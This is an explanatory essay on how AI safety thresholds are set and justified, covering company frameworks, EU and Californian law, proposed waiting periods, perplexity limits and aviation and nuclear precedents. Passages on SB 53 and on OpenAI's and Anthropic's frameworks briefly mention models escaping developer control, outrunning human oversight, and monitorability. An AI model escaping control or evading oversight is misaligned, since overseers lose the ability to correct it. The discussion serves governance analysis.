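# Can AI safety thresholds be justified by practical judgement rather than formal derivation?

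## What is an AI safety threshold, and what would justify one?

An AI safety threshold is a point, set in advance, at which the developer of an AI model must take an otherwise optional precaution, such as guarding the model more closely against theft, restricting who may use it, delaying its release, or not releasing it at all. Similar thresholds are common in ordinary life. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert discussion at the 2025 AI Action Summit, starts with the examples of heatwaves and floods. Temperatures and river levels rise gradually, and there is no natural point at which hot weather becomes a heatwave, but a city needs to set a figure so that it knows when to open its cooling centres.

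AI developers set their thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless they reduced them, and lawmakers have also set some thresholds. Perhaps people can derive the right threshold from principles, roughly as an engineer calculates the load on a beam. Or the choice may ultimately depend on the considered judgement of whoever sets the threshold, in which case it matters a good deal whether that judgement is good enough.

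### Compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes three quantities that a threshold can measure.

A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A capability threshold names something the model can do. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, has a level for a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. AI has few of these so far, but aviation has used them for decades. In the United States, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed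 one in a billion per flight-hour.

The closer the quantity is to the harm, the harder it is to measure. A developer knows how much computation it has used and can forecast the figure before training starts. Finding out what a model can do requires tests, which are slower and easier to dispute. Estimating the probability that someone will use the model to kill people requires judgements about who the attackers are, their number and competence, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore treat compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, and they call compute a very imperfect proxy.

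Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on which quantity the threshold measures. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's is based on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's is based on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale". A model that automates attacks could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's if, for example, few attackers had access to it.

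### What a complete risk threshold contains

GovAI's paper gives a template for a risk threshold, in which a model may add at most Y percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals use AI to do economic damage of size X. In an invented example, X is a billion dollars, Y is 0.1, and the chance of such an attack in the coming year is 2% without the model. The developer may then release the model only if the chance stays at or below 2.1%.

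A threshold is incomplete until someone specifies which events count toward it. US regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total hardly changed (three times 30 is 90), but a launch with high debris risk and almost no toxic risk could fail under the old rule and pass under the new one. In general, a limit that covers fewer scenarios has to be stricter, because those scenarios make up only part of the total risk.

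The period matters for the same reason. Koessler and colleagues remark that twelve months would suit a company's planning cycle. But a group might need several years to build a biological weapon, and its attack would then fall outside the count. Territory is easier to settle, because companies sell access worldwide and there is little reason to count harm in only one country. Causation is much harder. Lawyers ask whether the harm would have happened but for the act in question, and by that test a widely used model contributes to an enormous number of events. One could count only direct harms, which would include an attack planned with the model's help but exclude the troubles of workers the model displaces. The line between direct and indirect harm will often be unclear.

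A threshold defined as an "increase" in risk also needs a baseline, the state of the world against which the increase is measured. The risk a model adds to the baseline is called marginal risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers use many different baselines, including human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that most frameworks compare a new model with AI that is already available. If the baseline moves with each release, risk can build up without any single model exceeding the limit. In the invented example above, suppose the company releases four models in a row and each adds 0.08 points to the risk left by the one before. Every release passes the 0.1 test, but together they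 add 0.32 points, more than three times what the company said it would allow. Ziosi and colleagues compare this gradual build-up to a frog in slowly heating water.

The pattern has to use percentage points, an absolute measure, because the harm from a relative increase depends on the baseline. As Koessler and colleagues put it, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

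### The three decisions behind a threshold

Whatever quantity a threshold uses, somebody has to make three decisions to set and apply it: how much risk is acceptable, which observable sign will stand in for that much risk, and whether a new model shows that sign. For biological weapons, a company might accept an increase of 0.1 percentage points in yearly risk. It might choose as its sign that untrained people can complete a certain laboratory procedure with the model's help. If eleven out of forty people in a trial then succeed with the model and seven out of forty succeed without it, the company has to decide whether that result shows the sign.

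Judgement can enter at each of these in a different way. One judgement is how much risk to accept, which facts about the model can't settle. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way of certifying AI systems statistically, argues that nobody can infer the acceptable failure rate from the system's behaviour or derive it from training data, so someone outside has to stipulate it before a test can have a pass mark. Choosing a sign is difficult mainly because the link between capability and harm depends on conditions outside the laboratory, which change. The result of the trial may depend on who is using the model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* criticises company thresholds for often leaving unclear whether that person is a novice or an expert, since a model that is useless to one may be very useful to the other.

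A company can also define severe harm without deciding how much risk of it to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores company policies, gave OpenAI only partial credit for defining its risk tolerance. OpenAI did define severe harm (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), but the scorers found no explicit link between that definition and its capability thresholds. A company that releases a model still accepts the risk that comes with it, even if it never stated how much risk it would tolerate.

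It helps, up to a point, to treat the acceptable level as a question of values for the public and the other two as questions of fact for engineers. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a study for the US nuclear regulator, thought that debates become much clearer when people try to separate fact from value, but that a clean separation is often impossible because values shape which facts people look for. A chapter on judgement from the US National Academies reports a similar argument from risk researchers, that deciding which dangers to define as risks and measure already requires judgements and values. In the laboratory trial, the company can't decide how strong the evidence must be before it acts without deciding whether a false alarm is worse than a missed danger, which a statistician can't settle from the data.

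### Derivation

Formal derivation here means using an explicit rule to reach a threshold from stated premises, so that anyone who accepts the premises gets the same result. The premises may include values. When Fischhoff and colleagues wrote that the search for an "objective method" was "doomed to failure", they meant methods that claim to be free of values. Their argument rules out deriving a threshold from facts alone, but it doesn't rule out deriving one from facts and openly stated values.

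Here is a derivation in miniature, with invented confidence levels.

1. Nobody should release a model in a form that adds more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack with a thousand deaths. (90% confident)
2. A model that can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, released without extra safeguards, adds more than that. (80%)
3. Any model that passes test T can guide a novice in this way. (90%)

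It follows that nobody should release a model that passes test T without extra safeguards. The reasoning is valid: if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. But how confident may the company be in it? A theorem of the philosopher Patrick Suppes, which the logician Ernest Adams later built on, gives the answer. Call the uncertainty of a statement one minus its probability. Then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) sets out, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises:

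U(conclusion) ≤ 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4

So the argument guarantees the company only 60% confidence. This worst case can occur when the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them. If the premises are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%. The conclusion might also be true for a different reason, but then this derivation is not what supports it.

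A fourth premise might be that the extra safeguards will bring the risk back under 0.1 points, again at 90% confidence. Adding it supports the fuller conclusion that the model may be released once it has those safeguards, but the guaranteed confidence drops to 50%. A threshold derived to three decimal places by a long calculation can therefore be much less reliable than it looks.

Some philosophers would object that premise 1 is a value judgement and that it makes no sense to be 90% confident in a value. The figure could instead be the company's estimate of how likely it is to still accept the premise after hearing the objections to it. People probably mean something like that when they say they are fairly sure a risk is too high. On either reading, the derivation is useful because it shows which premise is most doubtful. Here that is premise 2, so the next study should address it.

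### Judgement

Practical judgement means weighing the relevant reasons in a particular case without a rule that fixes the result, while remaining answerable for the reasons given. A doctor uses it to decide whether a patient can go home. She has no formula, but a colleague can ask her why and point out, for example, that she overlooked the patient's temperature chart.

Practical judgement differs from a hunch because it rests on reasons that others can challenge. Suppose a company decides to require safeguards once a model gives real help to biology graduates, rather than waiting until it can help complete novices. Its reasons are that there are very many graduates, that trials with novices take months, and that nobody can undo an epidemic. A critic replies that graduates can already get this help from textbooks, so the threshold would impose safeguards on harmless models. The company must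 then either produce evidence that the textbooks leave out the hard steps or move the threshold. If it had acted on a hunch, it would have no evidence to produce, and if it had chosen the threshold arbitrarily, the way a country picks a side of the road to drive on, it would have no reason to care about the textbooks.

Practical judgement does not guarantee a single result. A second team could weigh the same reasons, give more weight to the textbooks, and set the threshold elsewhere without making a logical error. A formal derivation rules this out among people who accept its premises. But people who start from different premises can still reach different thresholds, and when the premises are themselves judgement calls, much of the disagreement has only shifted to the choice of premises.

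People also combine judgement and formal derivation in practice. They use judgement to choose a derivation's premises, and they can treat its result as one reason among several. GovAI's paper recommends using risk thresholds in roughly this second way for now, to inform decisions without determining them.

### What people want from a justification

Suppose a company publishes a threshold and someone asks what justifies it. They could be asking for any of four things.

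The most obvious justification for a threshold is that it leads to the right decision, stopping the models that would have done serious harm and letting the others through. This is also the hardest justification to establish, because the harms are rare or have never happened, so a bad threshold can look fine for years. Fischhoff and colleagues listed seven objectives for a method of deciding on acceptable risk, including logical soundness, practicality, openness to evaluation and political acceptability, but they did not include getting the right answer. They thought that nobody knew how to get right answers to such questions, and that it was sensible to avoid the known mistakes of each method.

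Consistency is easier to test. Equal risks should get equal treatment, whatever the danger and whichever company built the model. Koessler and colleagues point out that capability thresholds set without estimating risk may unintentionally allow far more risk from one kind of capability than from another. A derivation has an advantage here because it applies the same rule every time, though it also repeats any error in that rule.

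Someone who asks for a threshold to be justified may want outsiders to be able to see the reasons for it, test the factual claims behind it and find out whether a given model has crossed it. Anterola and colleagues think companies' present thresholds do badly by this standard, because companies set them ad hoc, give limited justification and often rely on tests they don't share. A threshold based on judgement can be open to checking if the reasons are written down, while a formally derived one can fail the same standard if half its inputs are confidential.

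Finally, a threshold might be justified by the acceptance of the people exposed to the risk. Most of the people an engineered epidemic would kill have no contract with an AI company and no say in what it releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues on such grounds that industry cannot set the tolerances alone, and cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set them. A survey of experts cannot show, however, what level of risk the people exposed to it would accept. The participants in the OECD account wanted the public involved as well, and warned that a precise probability can hide a value judgement.

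## What reasons do AI companies and lawmakers give for their thresholds?

Companies and lawmakers usually explain why they have a threshold, but much less often why they set it where they did. A town can justify a speed limit outside a school by the danger to children, but it needs a further reason to choose 20 miles an hour over 25. Most published reasons for AI thresholds support only the need for a limit, and its level rests on the judgement of whoever wrote it.

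### Severe harm and biological weapons

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from a definition of severe harm: thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to a footnote, OpenAI wanted a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. That is a sensible reason for a high bar, but it would also support a bar of 500 deaths or 50,000.

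OpenAI uses five criteria to decide whether to track a danger. There must be a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm, and a way to test for the capability. The harm must be severe as defined, new in the sense that people could not have caused it with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In the 2025 text, three dangers meet all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI.

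OpenAI sets two levels for each danger. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical when it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm. OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development, and it commits to halting development until it has specified which safeguards would be enough.

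For biological weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can complete the production of a biological threat without human help. OpenAI argues that a model at High would make attacks by non-state groups more likely and more frequent, and that a new agent developed at Critical could kill millions of people while society had few defences. These are plausible reasons to expect more harm, but OpenAI's definitions include no estimate of how many more attacks would follow and no number that it would tolerate, so someone has to decide in each case how much help is "meaningful".

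Fixing the baseline at 2021 helps because it stops risk from building up unnoticed from one release to the next. OpenAI presumably chose that year because capable chatbots reached the public soon after. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance document for regulators and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

Anthropic sets similar biological thresholds. Version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, has one threshold for a model that significantly helps people who have basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. A higher threshold covers a model that helps expert teams make new weapons, with potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic includes these thresholds in its recommendations for the whole industry and says the aim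 is to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", but it doesn't say how low that is.

Two rivals settled on much the same pair of levels, but their agreement is at best mild evidence for those levels because the companies read each other's frameworks. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria and that its own reporting system parallels Anthropic's.

When Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, it explained that its researchers look for the paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then work out the minimum capability a model would need to play a part in it. This is close to a derivation, since a fully described path and a definition of severe harm would together largely determine the threshold. However, the September 2025 version does not put a number on "severe". A model reaches the biological threshold if it helps attackers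 with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale, and two careful readers could disagree by a factor of a hundred about what that scale is.

### How much faster AI research may go

All three companies also set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace, so that two years of progress happen in one. Anthropic reworded this threshold in version 3.1 of its policy, in April 2026, after readers said the definition could be clearer. OpenAI's Critical level is a fivefold speed-up. A model reaches it by producing an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3 in about four weeks, a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. A superhuman AI researcher would also count. Google DeepMind's corresponding level requires progress to accelerate "substantially" from historical rates,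 but doesn't specify a multiple.

The companies set different numerical thresholds for similar reasons. OpenAI fears that new capabilities and risks would appear faster than its oversight could identify and deal with them. Anthropic is concerned that very fast progress in some areas of research could threaten international security or upset the balance of power.

OpenAI's reason could support a specific number if the company also stated how fast oversight works. Suppose a safety team needs eight weeks to examine a new generation of models. If a generation arrives every 20 weeks, the team can keep up until development reaches 2.5 times that speed (20 ÷ 8). At double speed, a generation arrives every ten weeks and the team still copes, but at five times the speed, one arrives every four weeks and the team falls far behind. On these figures, Anthropic's threshold would trigger a little early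 and OpenAI's much too late. The real calculation would be more complicated, because AI can speed up safety work too. But neither company derives its multiple from an estimate of how long oversight takes.

Anthropic once quantified the doubling. In its October 2024 policy, it estimated that effective training compute, which is raw computation adjusted for better algorithms, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years' growth in one year would therefore be roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35). This calculation makes the threshold easier to check against data, but it doesn't support choosing two years rather than three, because Anthropic assumed the two-year figure from the start.

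OpenAI gives a reason that bears on where it sets High, its lower level for AI research. A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very able mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI wants large investments in safety and security to be in place by the time a model reaches Critical, the higher level, so it needs an earlier milestone by which it has made significant progress on them. High has to come early enough for OpenAI to finish that work in time. Someone could check whether it does by estimating how long the work will take and how quickly models will move from High to Critical.

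The exact multiple has begun to matter in practice. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That figure is close to Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's, though METR's measure may not match the one in Anthropic's policy.

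### Limits in law

The EU's AI Act has the best-known threshold, 10<sup>25</sup> training operations. A model that exceeds it is legally presumed to have the capabilities of a systemic-risk model. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models that used less computation as systemic-risk models.

The Act counts operations because, according to its preamble, computation was one of the relevant approximations to capability at the time. The drafters expected the figure to become outdated, so they gave the Commission power to change it as algorithms and hardware improve, and wanted benchmarks to supplement it. In December 2023, the Commission justified the position of the threshold by saying that it captured the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. This explanation shows which models lawmakers wanted to include,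 but not that models just above the line are dangerous or that those just below it are safe.

As algorithms improve, models trained with less computation than a fixed threshold can become more capable. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, then after three years a model trained with just under 10<sup>25</sup> operations would match one that originally needed eight times as many, but it would still fall below the threshold.

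California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European figure. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the act lists, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. The legislature gave no reason for choosing 50 people or a billion dollars.

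Recent changes in these figures suggest that lawmakers set them by negotiation or convention rather than calculation. SB 1047, the Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a threshold of $500 million and referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number. New York's legislature first passed its AI safety bill in June 2025 with thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion. Perhaps the drafters had good reasons to double or halve a figure, but they did not include them in the bills.

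The casualty and dollar figures can also be checked against each other. If 50 casualties and a billion dollars in damage are meant to be equally serious, they imply a rate of $20 million per casualty. OpenAI's thousands of casualties and hundreds of billions of dollars imply something like $100 million per casualty (a hundred billion divided by a thousand). The drafters may never have intended any exchange rate, and the figures may just be round numbers that sound serious. But a derivation from stated values would have to make these rates consistent or explain why they needn't be.

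SB 53 also provides only part of a risk threshold. GovAI's template includes a size of harm and a probability, but SB 53 specifies only the size and describes the probability as "foreseeable and material". The legislature used its definition of catastrophic risk mainly to decide what companies must write about. Large developers must publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't specify where those thresholds should be.

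The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk for each of the main dangers, including at least one tier that their model has not yet reached. A developer must explain and justify how it uses these tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin by acting before the point where it thinks danger begins. The Code does not set an acceptable level of risk. Each company chooses its own, as a number or a description, and must argue for it.

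| Threshold | Number | Reason its authors state | What the reason leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: severe harm | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | A high bar directs attention to the worst risks | Why thousands, and how likely such a harm may be |
| OpenAI: High, biological | None | Help for novices would make attacks more likely and frequent | How much help is "meaningful" |
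| OpenAI: Critical, AI research | Fivefold speed-up for several months | New risks could outrun oversight | How fast oversight can work |
| Anthropic: biological and chemical | None (COVID-19 as a comparison) | To keep catastrophic risks reliably low | How low |
| Anthropic: AI research | Doubling of the rate of progress | Very fast progress could threaten international security | Why double |
| Google DeepMind: all dangers | None | The minimum capability needed to play a part in severe harm | How much harm is severe |
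| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Computation approximates capability, and the figure captured the leading models of 2023 | Whether those models were dangerous |
| EU Code of Practice | None | Companies must justify their own criteria | The acceptable level of risk |
| California SB 53: harm | More than 50 people, or a billion dollars | None for either figure | Why these figures, and what probability is acceptable |
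| California SB 53: computation | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | None for the figure | Why ten times the EU's |

### An outside grading of the companies

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria based on established principles of risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies and analyses risks, what it does about them and who is in charge. The companies scored between 8% and 35%.

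The scorers also calculated that a company would score 52% if it adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion. So companies could improve a good deal by copying one another, but almost half of the available marks were for things that no company did fully. Nearly all the companies failed to state a quantitative risk tolerance or to say at which capability they would pause development.

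A low score means that a framework differs from what the scorers expect, and some companies would dispute that expectation. Nobody has a record of AI-assisted epidemics like the one engineers have of aircraft failures, so a company might reasonably think that an invented probability would mislead people. But this defence doesn't help a company that gives neither a number nor an argument for its description. The grading also covers only what companies have written, and their risk management could be better or worse in practice.

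### Waiting before a model builds its successor

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proposed new kinds of limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined five principles for American legislation. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the loop in which each model helps to build a better one. He recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in this way. Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment.

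Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running out of control. He also argues, The Straits Times reports, that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately, and he says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. These arguments support having a wait, but they would support ten or thirty days as well as fourteen.

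Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested two waiting periods in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each of several generations of AI models. It is still short because researchers keep working during each wait with the previous generation, which is only slightly worse.

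In his first essay on the subject, in September, Amodei said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time. Their method could also be used to calculate the wait needed for a chosen delay. Between 14 and 60 days, each extra day of waiting adds almost two days of delay. If that rate held for longer waits, a full year's delay would need a wait of about six months. This rough extrapolation depends on a speculative model and on the premise that a year is enough, but it gives a reason for a specific number, and critics can say which premise they reject.

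The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks no such number addresses the main problem. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who doesn't know where the edge is. Slowing down a little won't save the driver, so he should stop. Häggström supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, once self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic. Even then, waiting 14 days for each would total only 84 days. Amodei rejects stopping as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because the benefits of AI are great. They disagree partly about how much slower development would reduce the danger, and choosing 90 days instead of 14 wouldn't resolve that.

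Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. The company says the delay has already let it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues. That supports the case for a delay, though the count alone can't show whether six weeks is enough. The decision to end the delay depends on whether the company is satisfied, which is largely a matter of practical judgement. Outsiders could assess that judgement if Anthropic published what would satisfy it.

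Amodei's remaining proposals leave larger gaps. One would let the authorities block the training or use of a model whose capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. The Greek trade outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests, but it gives no figure for the limits. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", though the blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he asserts this more than he argues for it. Even if Amodei is right, a legislator would still need to know how small the risk has to be before a company may proceed.

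### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI wants the industry to agree on limits to how intelligent models may become. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that an AI far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, even if it has exactly the aims its makers intended. The limits would move as safety techniques and human abilities improve. OpenAI proposes measuring intelligence with perplexity alongside other evaluations.

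Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that it gave to the token that really came next at step i, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>)

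and perplexity is e raised to that power. Suppose that the model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 at one step and 1/8 at the next. The geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, and the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gives log-perplexity figures for the company's models. The figures come from a fixed sample of company code that OpenAI kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models at about 0.76 began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these values correspond to perplexities of about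 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

Pachocki defends the measure by arguing that these seemingly tiny differences have come with large changes. New abilities have tended to appear as prediction improved, whatever methods the developers used, so a limit on perplexity would still be meaningful if AI took over the research. Perplexity also reflects algorithmic improvements that compute thresholds miss, because better algorithms lower a model's perplexity even when its computation stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls perplexity a natural thing to track and limit.

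Pachocki himself lists several problems, Mint's *Explained* reports, including that perplexity misses improvements made after the first stage of training. For example, letting a model reason step by step before it answers makes it far more capable but leaves its perplexity unchanged. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit on perplexity alone would have treated the two models as nearly equal.

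Companies also can't compare their scores directly, because they test on different texts and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a model gives each of two successive tokens a probability of 1/2, for a log-perplexity of 0.69. If another company's system treats the pair as one token, an equally good model gives it a probability of 1/4 and scores 1.39. Developers could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, but the differences in training data would remain. Some of any text is also unpredictable, so no model can score below a certain floor, and nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects smaller gains to mean larger leaps in intelligence near the floor, so a step of 0.03 that is harmless far from it could be dangerous close to it.

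PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki proposed no first limit and no date for one. Setting one would be hard, since by his account it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, he expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. So nobody can yet justify a limit of 0.70 by showing that a particular danger begins at 0.69.

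Another argument for where to set a threshold is that developers should stop just short of the range where they expect surprises but can't say what those will be. That would put the first limit a little above 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. This would be a judgement based on what developers don't know, and rivals could fairly ask whether a range estimated from one company's code applies to their models.

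OpenAI does say that the criteria for going past the first limit should concern monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. Its reason is that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It gives no required level for this either, and it accepts that interpreting shared standards of this kind "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

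## How did nuclear power, aviation and chemical regulation arrive at their numbers?

Other industries have used numerical safety limits for decades, and the origins of several are documented. In each case, people measured or estimated a risk and chose how much of it to allow, but some limits depend more on that choice than others. Aviation's limit comes from a short calculation that starts with one major choice, while the one-in-a-million standard for chemicals is almost entirely a choice.

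### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s, according to an appendix in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration. British officials put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10% of them came from the design of the aircraft's own systems. They reasoned that a new aircraft's systems should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours.

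The officials then found it impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the results. They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, meaning states such as a total loss of control that one or more faults could bring about, and they gave each condition an equal share of the total:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

In the aviation calculation, the accident rate is a rough measurement, the one-tenth share attributed to aircraft systems is an estimate, and the figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft is an assumption that simplified the arithmetic. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended risk. The calculation starts from a value judgement that the systems of a new aircraft may be about as dangerous as those already flying.

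*Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the helicopter magazine *Vertical*, starts from a different figure, roughly four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per ten million, but regulators wanted flying to become safer, so they set the objective at one per ten million. If they had set it at four per ten million, the final limit would have been four in a billion. The two accounts reach the same round number from accident rates that differ by a factor of four, so the data can't have determined it very precisely.

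The same reasoning can also support a different number. Britain's Military Aviation Authority, in *RA1230*, allowed military aircraft one loss from technical faults per million flying hours, about ten times the rate allowed for an airliner's systems.

Engineers calculate a failure rate of one in a billion hours from the failure rates of parts, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years, too long to check by flying the aircraft. If two independent systems each fail about once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The calculation is badly wrong if one event, such as a fire or a burst tyre, can disable both systems, so the FAA asks manufacturers to look for shared causes of failure.

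The FAA also doesn't rely on the number alone. British officials had ruled that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, however improbable, and the FAA kept that principle. A manufacturer that calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of such a failure still doesn't meet the requirement if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA says it has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed using them and the other rules have proved acceptably safe in service. This service record justifies the figures better than the original arithmetic did, but it was available only after decades of flying.

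### A tenth of one percent

American nuclear officials at first worked without numerical risk goals. In the 1950s they could not calculate the probability of a reactor accident, so they made cautious assumptions and required several layers of protection. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), no method for doing so existed until a 1975 study. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety urged the agency to set numerical goals. The committee expected engineering judgement to remain the only or main basis for many decisions, and thought that numbers would give that judgement a yardstick.

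The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986. It started with the principle that individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", then quantified it. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

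Industry guidance converts these into yearly risks of 5 in ten million for prompt death and 2 in a million for cancer death. Those risks are 0.1% of the background rates, which are about 5 accidental deaths per 10,000 people a year and 2 cancer deaths per 1,000. Statisticians can measure the background rates, but the NRC had to choose the 0.1%. It reasoned that this was low enough for people near a plant to have no special concern about it. Many in the industry thought 1% more appropriate, and the NRC conceded that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

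A limit tied to other risks also changes when they do. If deaths in other accidents rose by half, the permitted risk from reactors would rise by half too, although no one would have a new reason to accept the higher risk.

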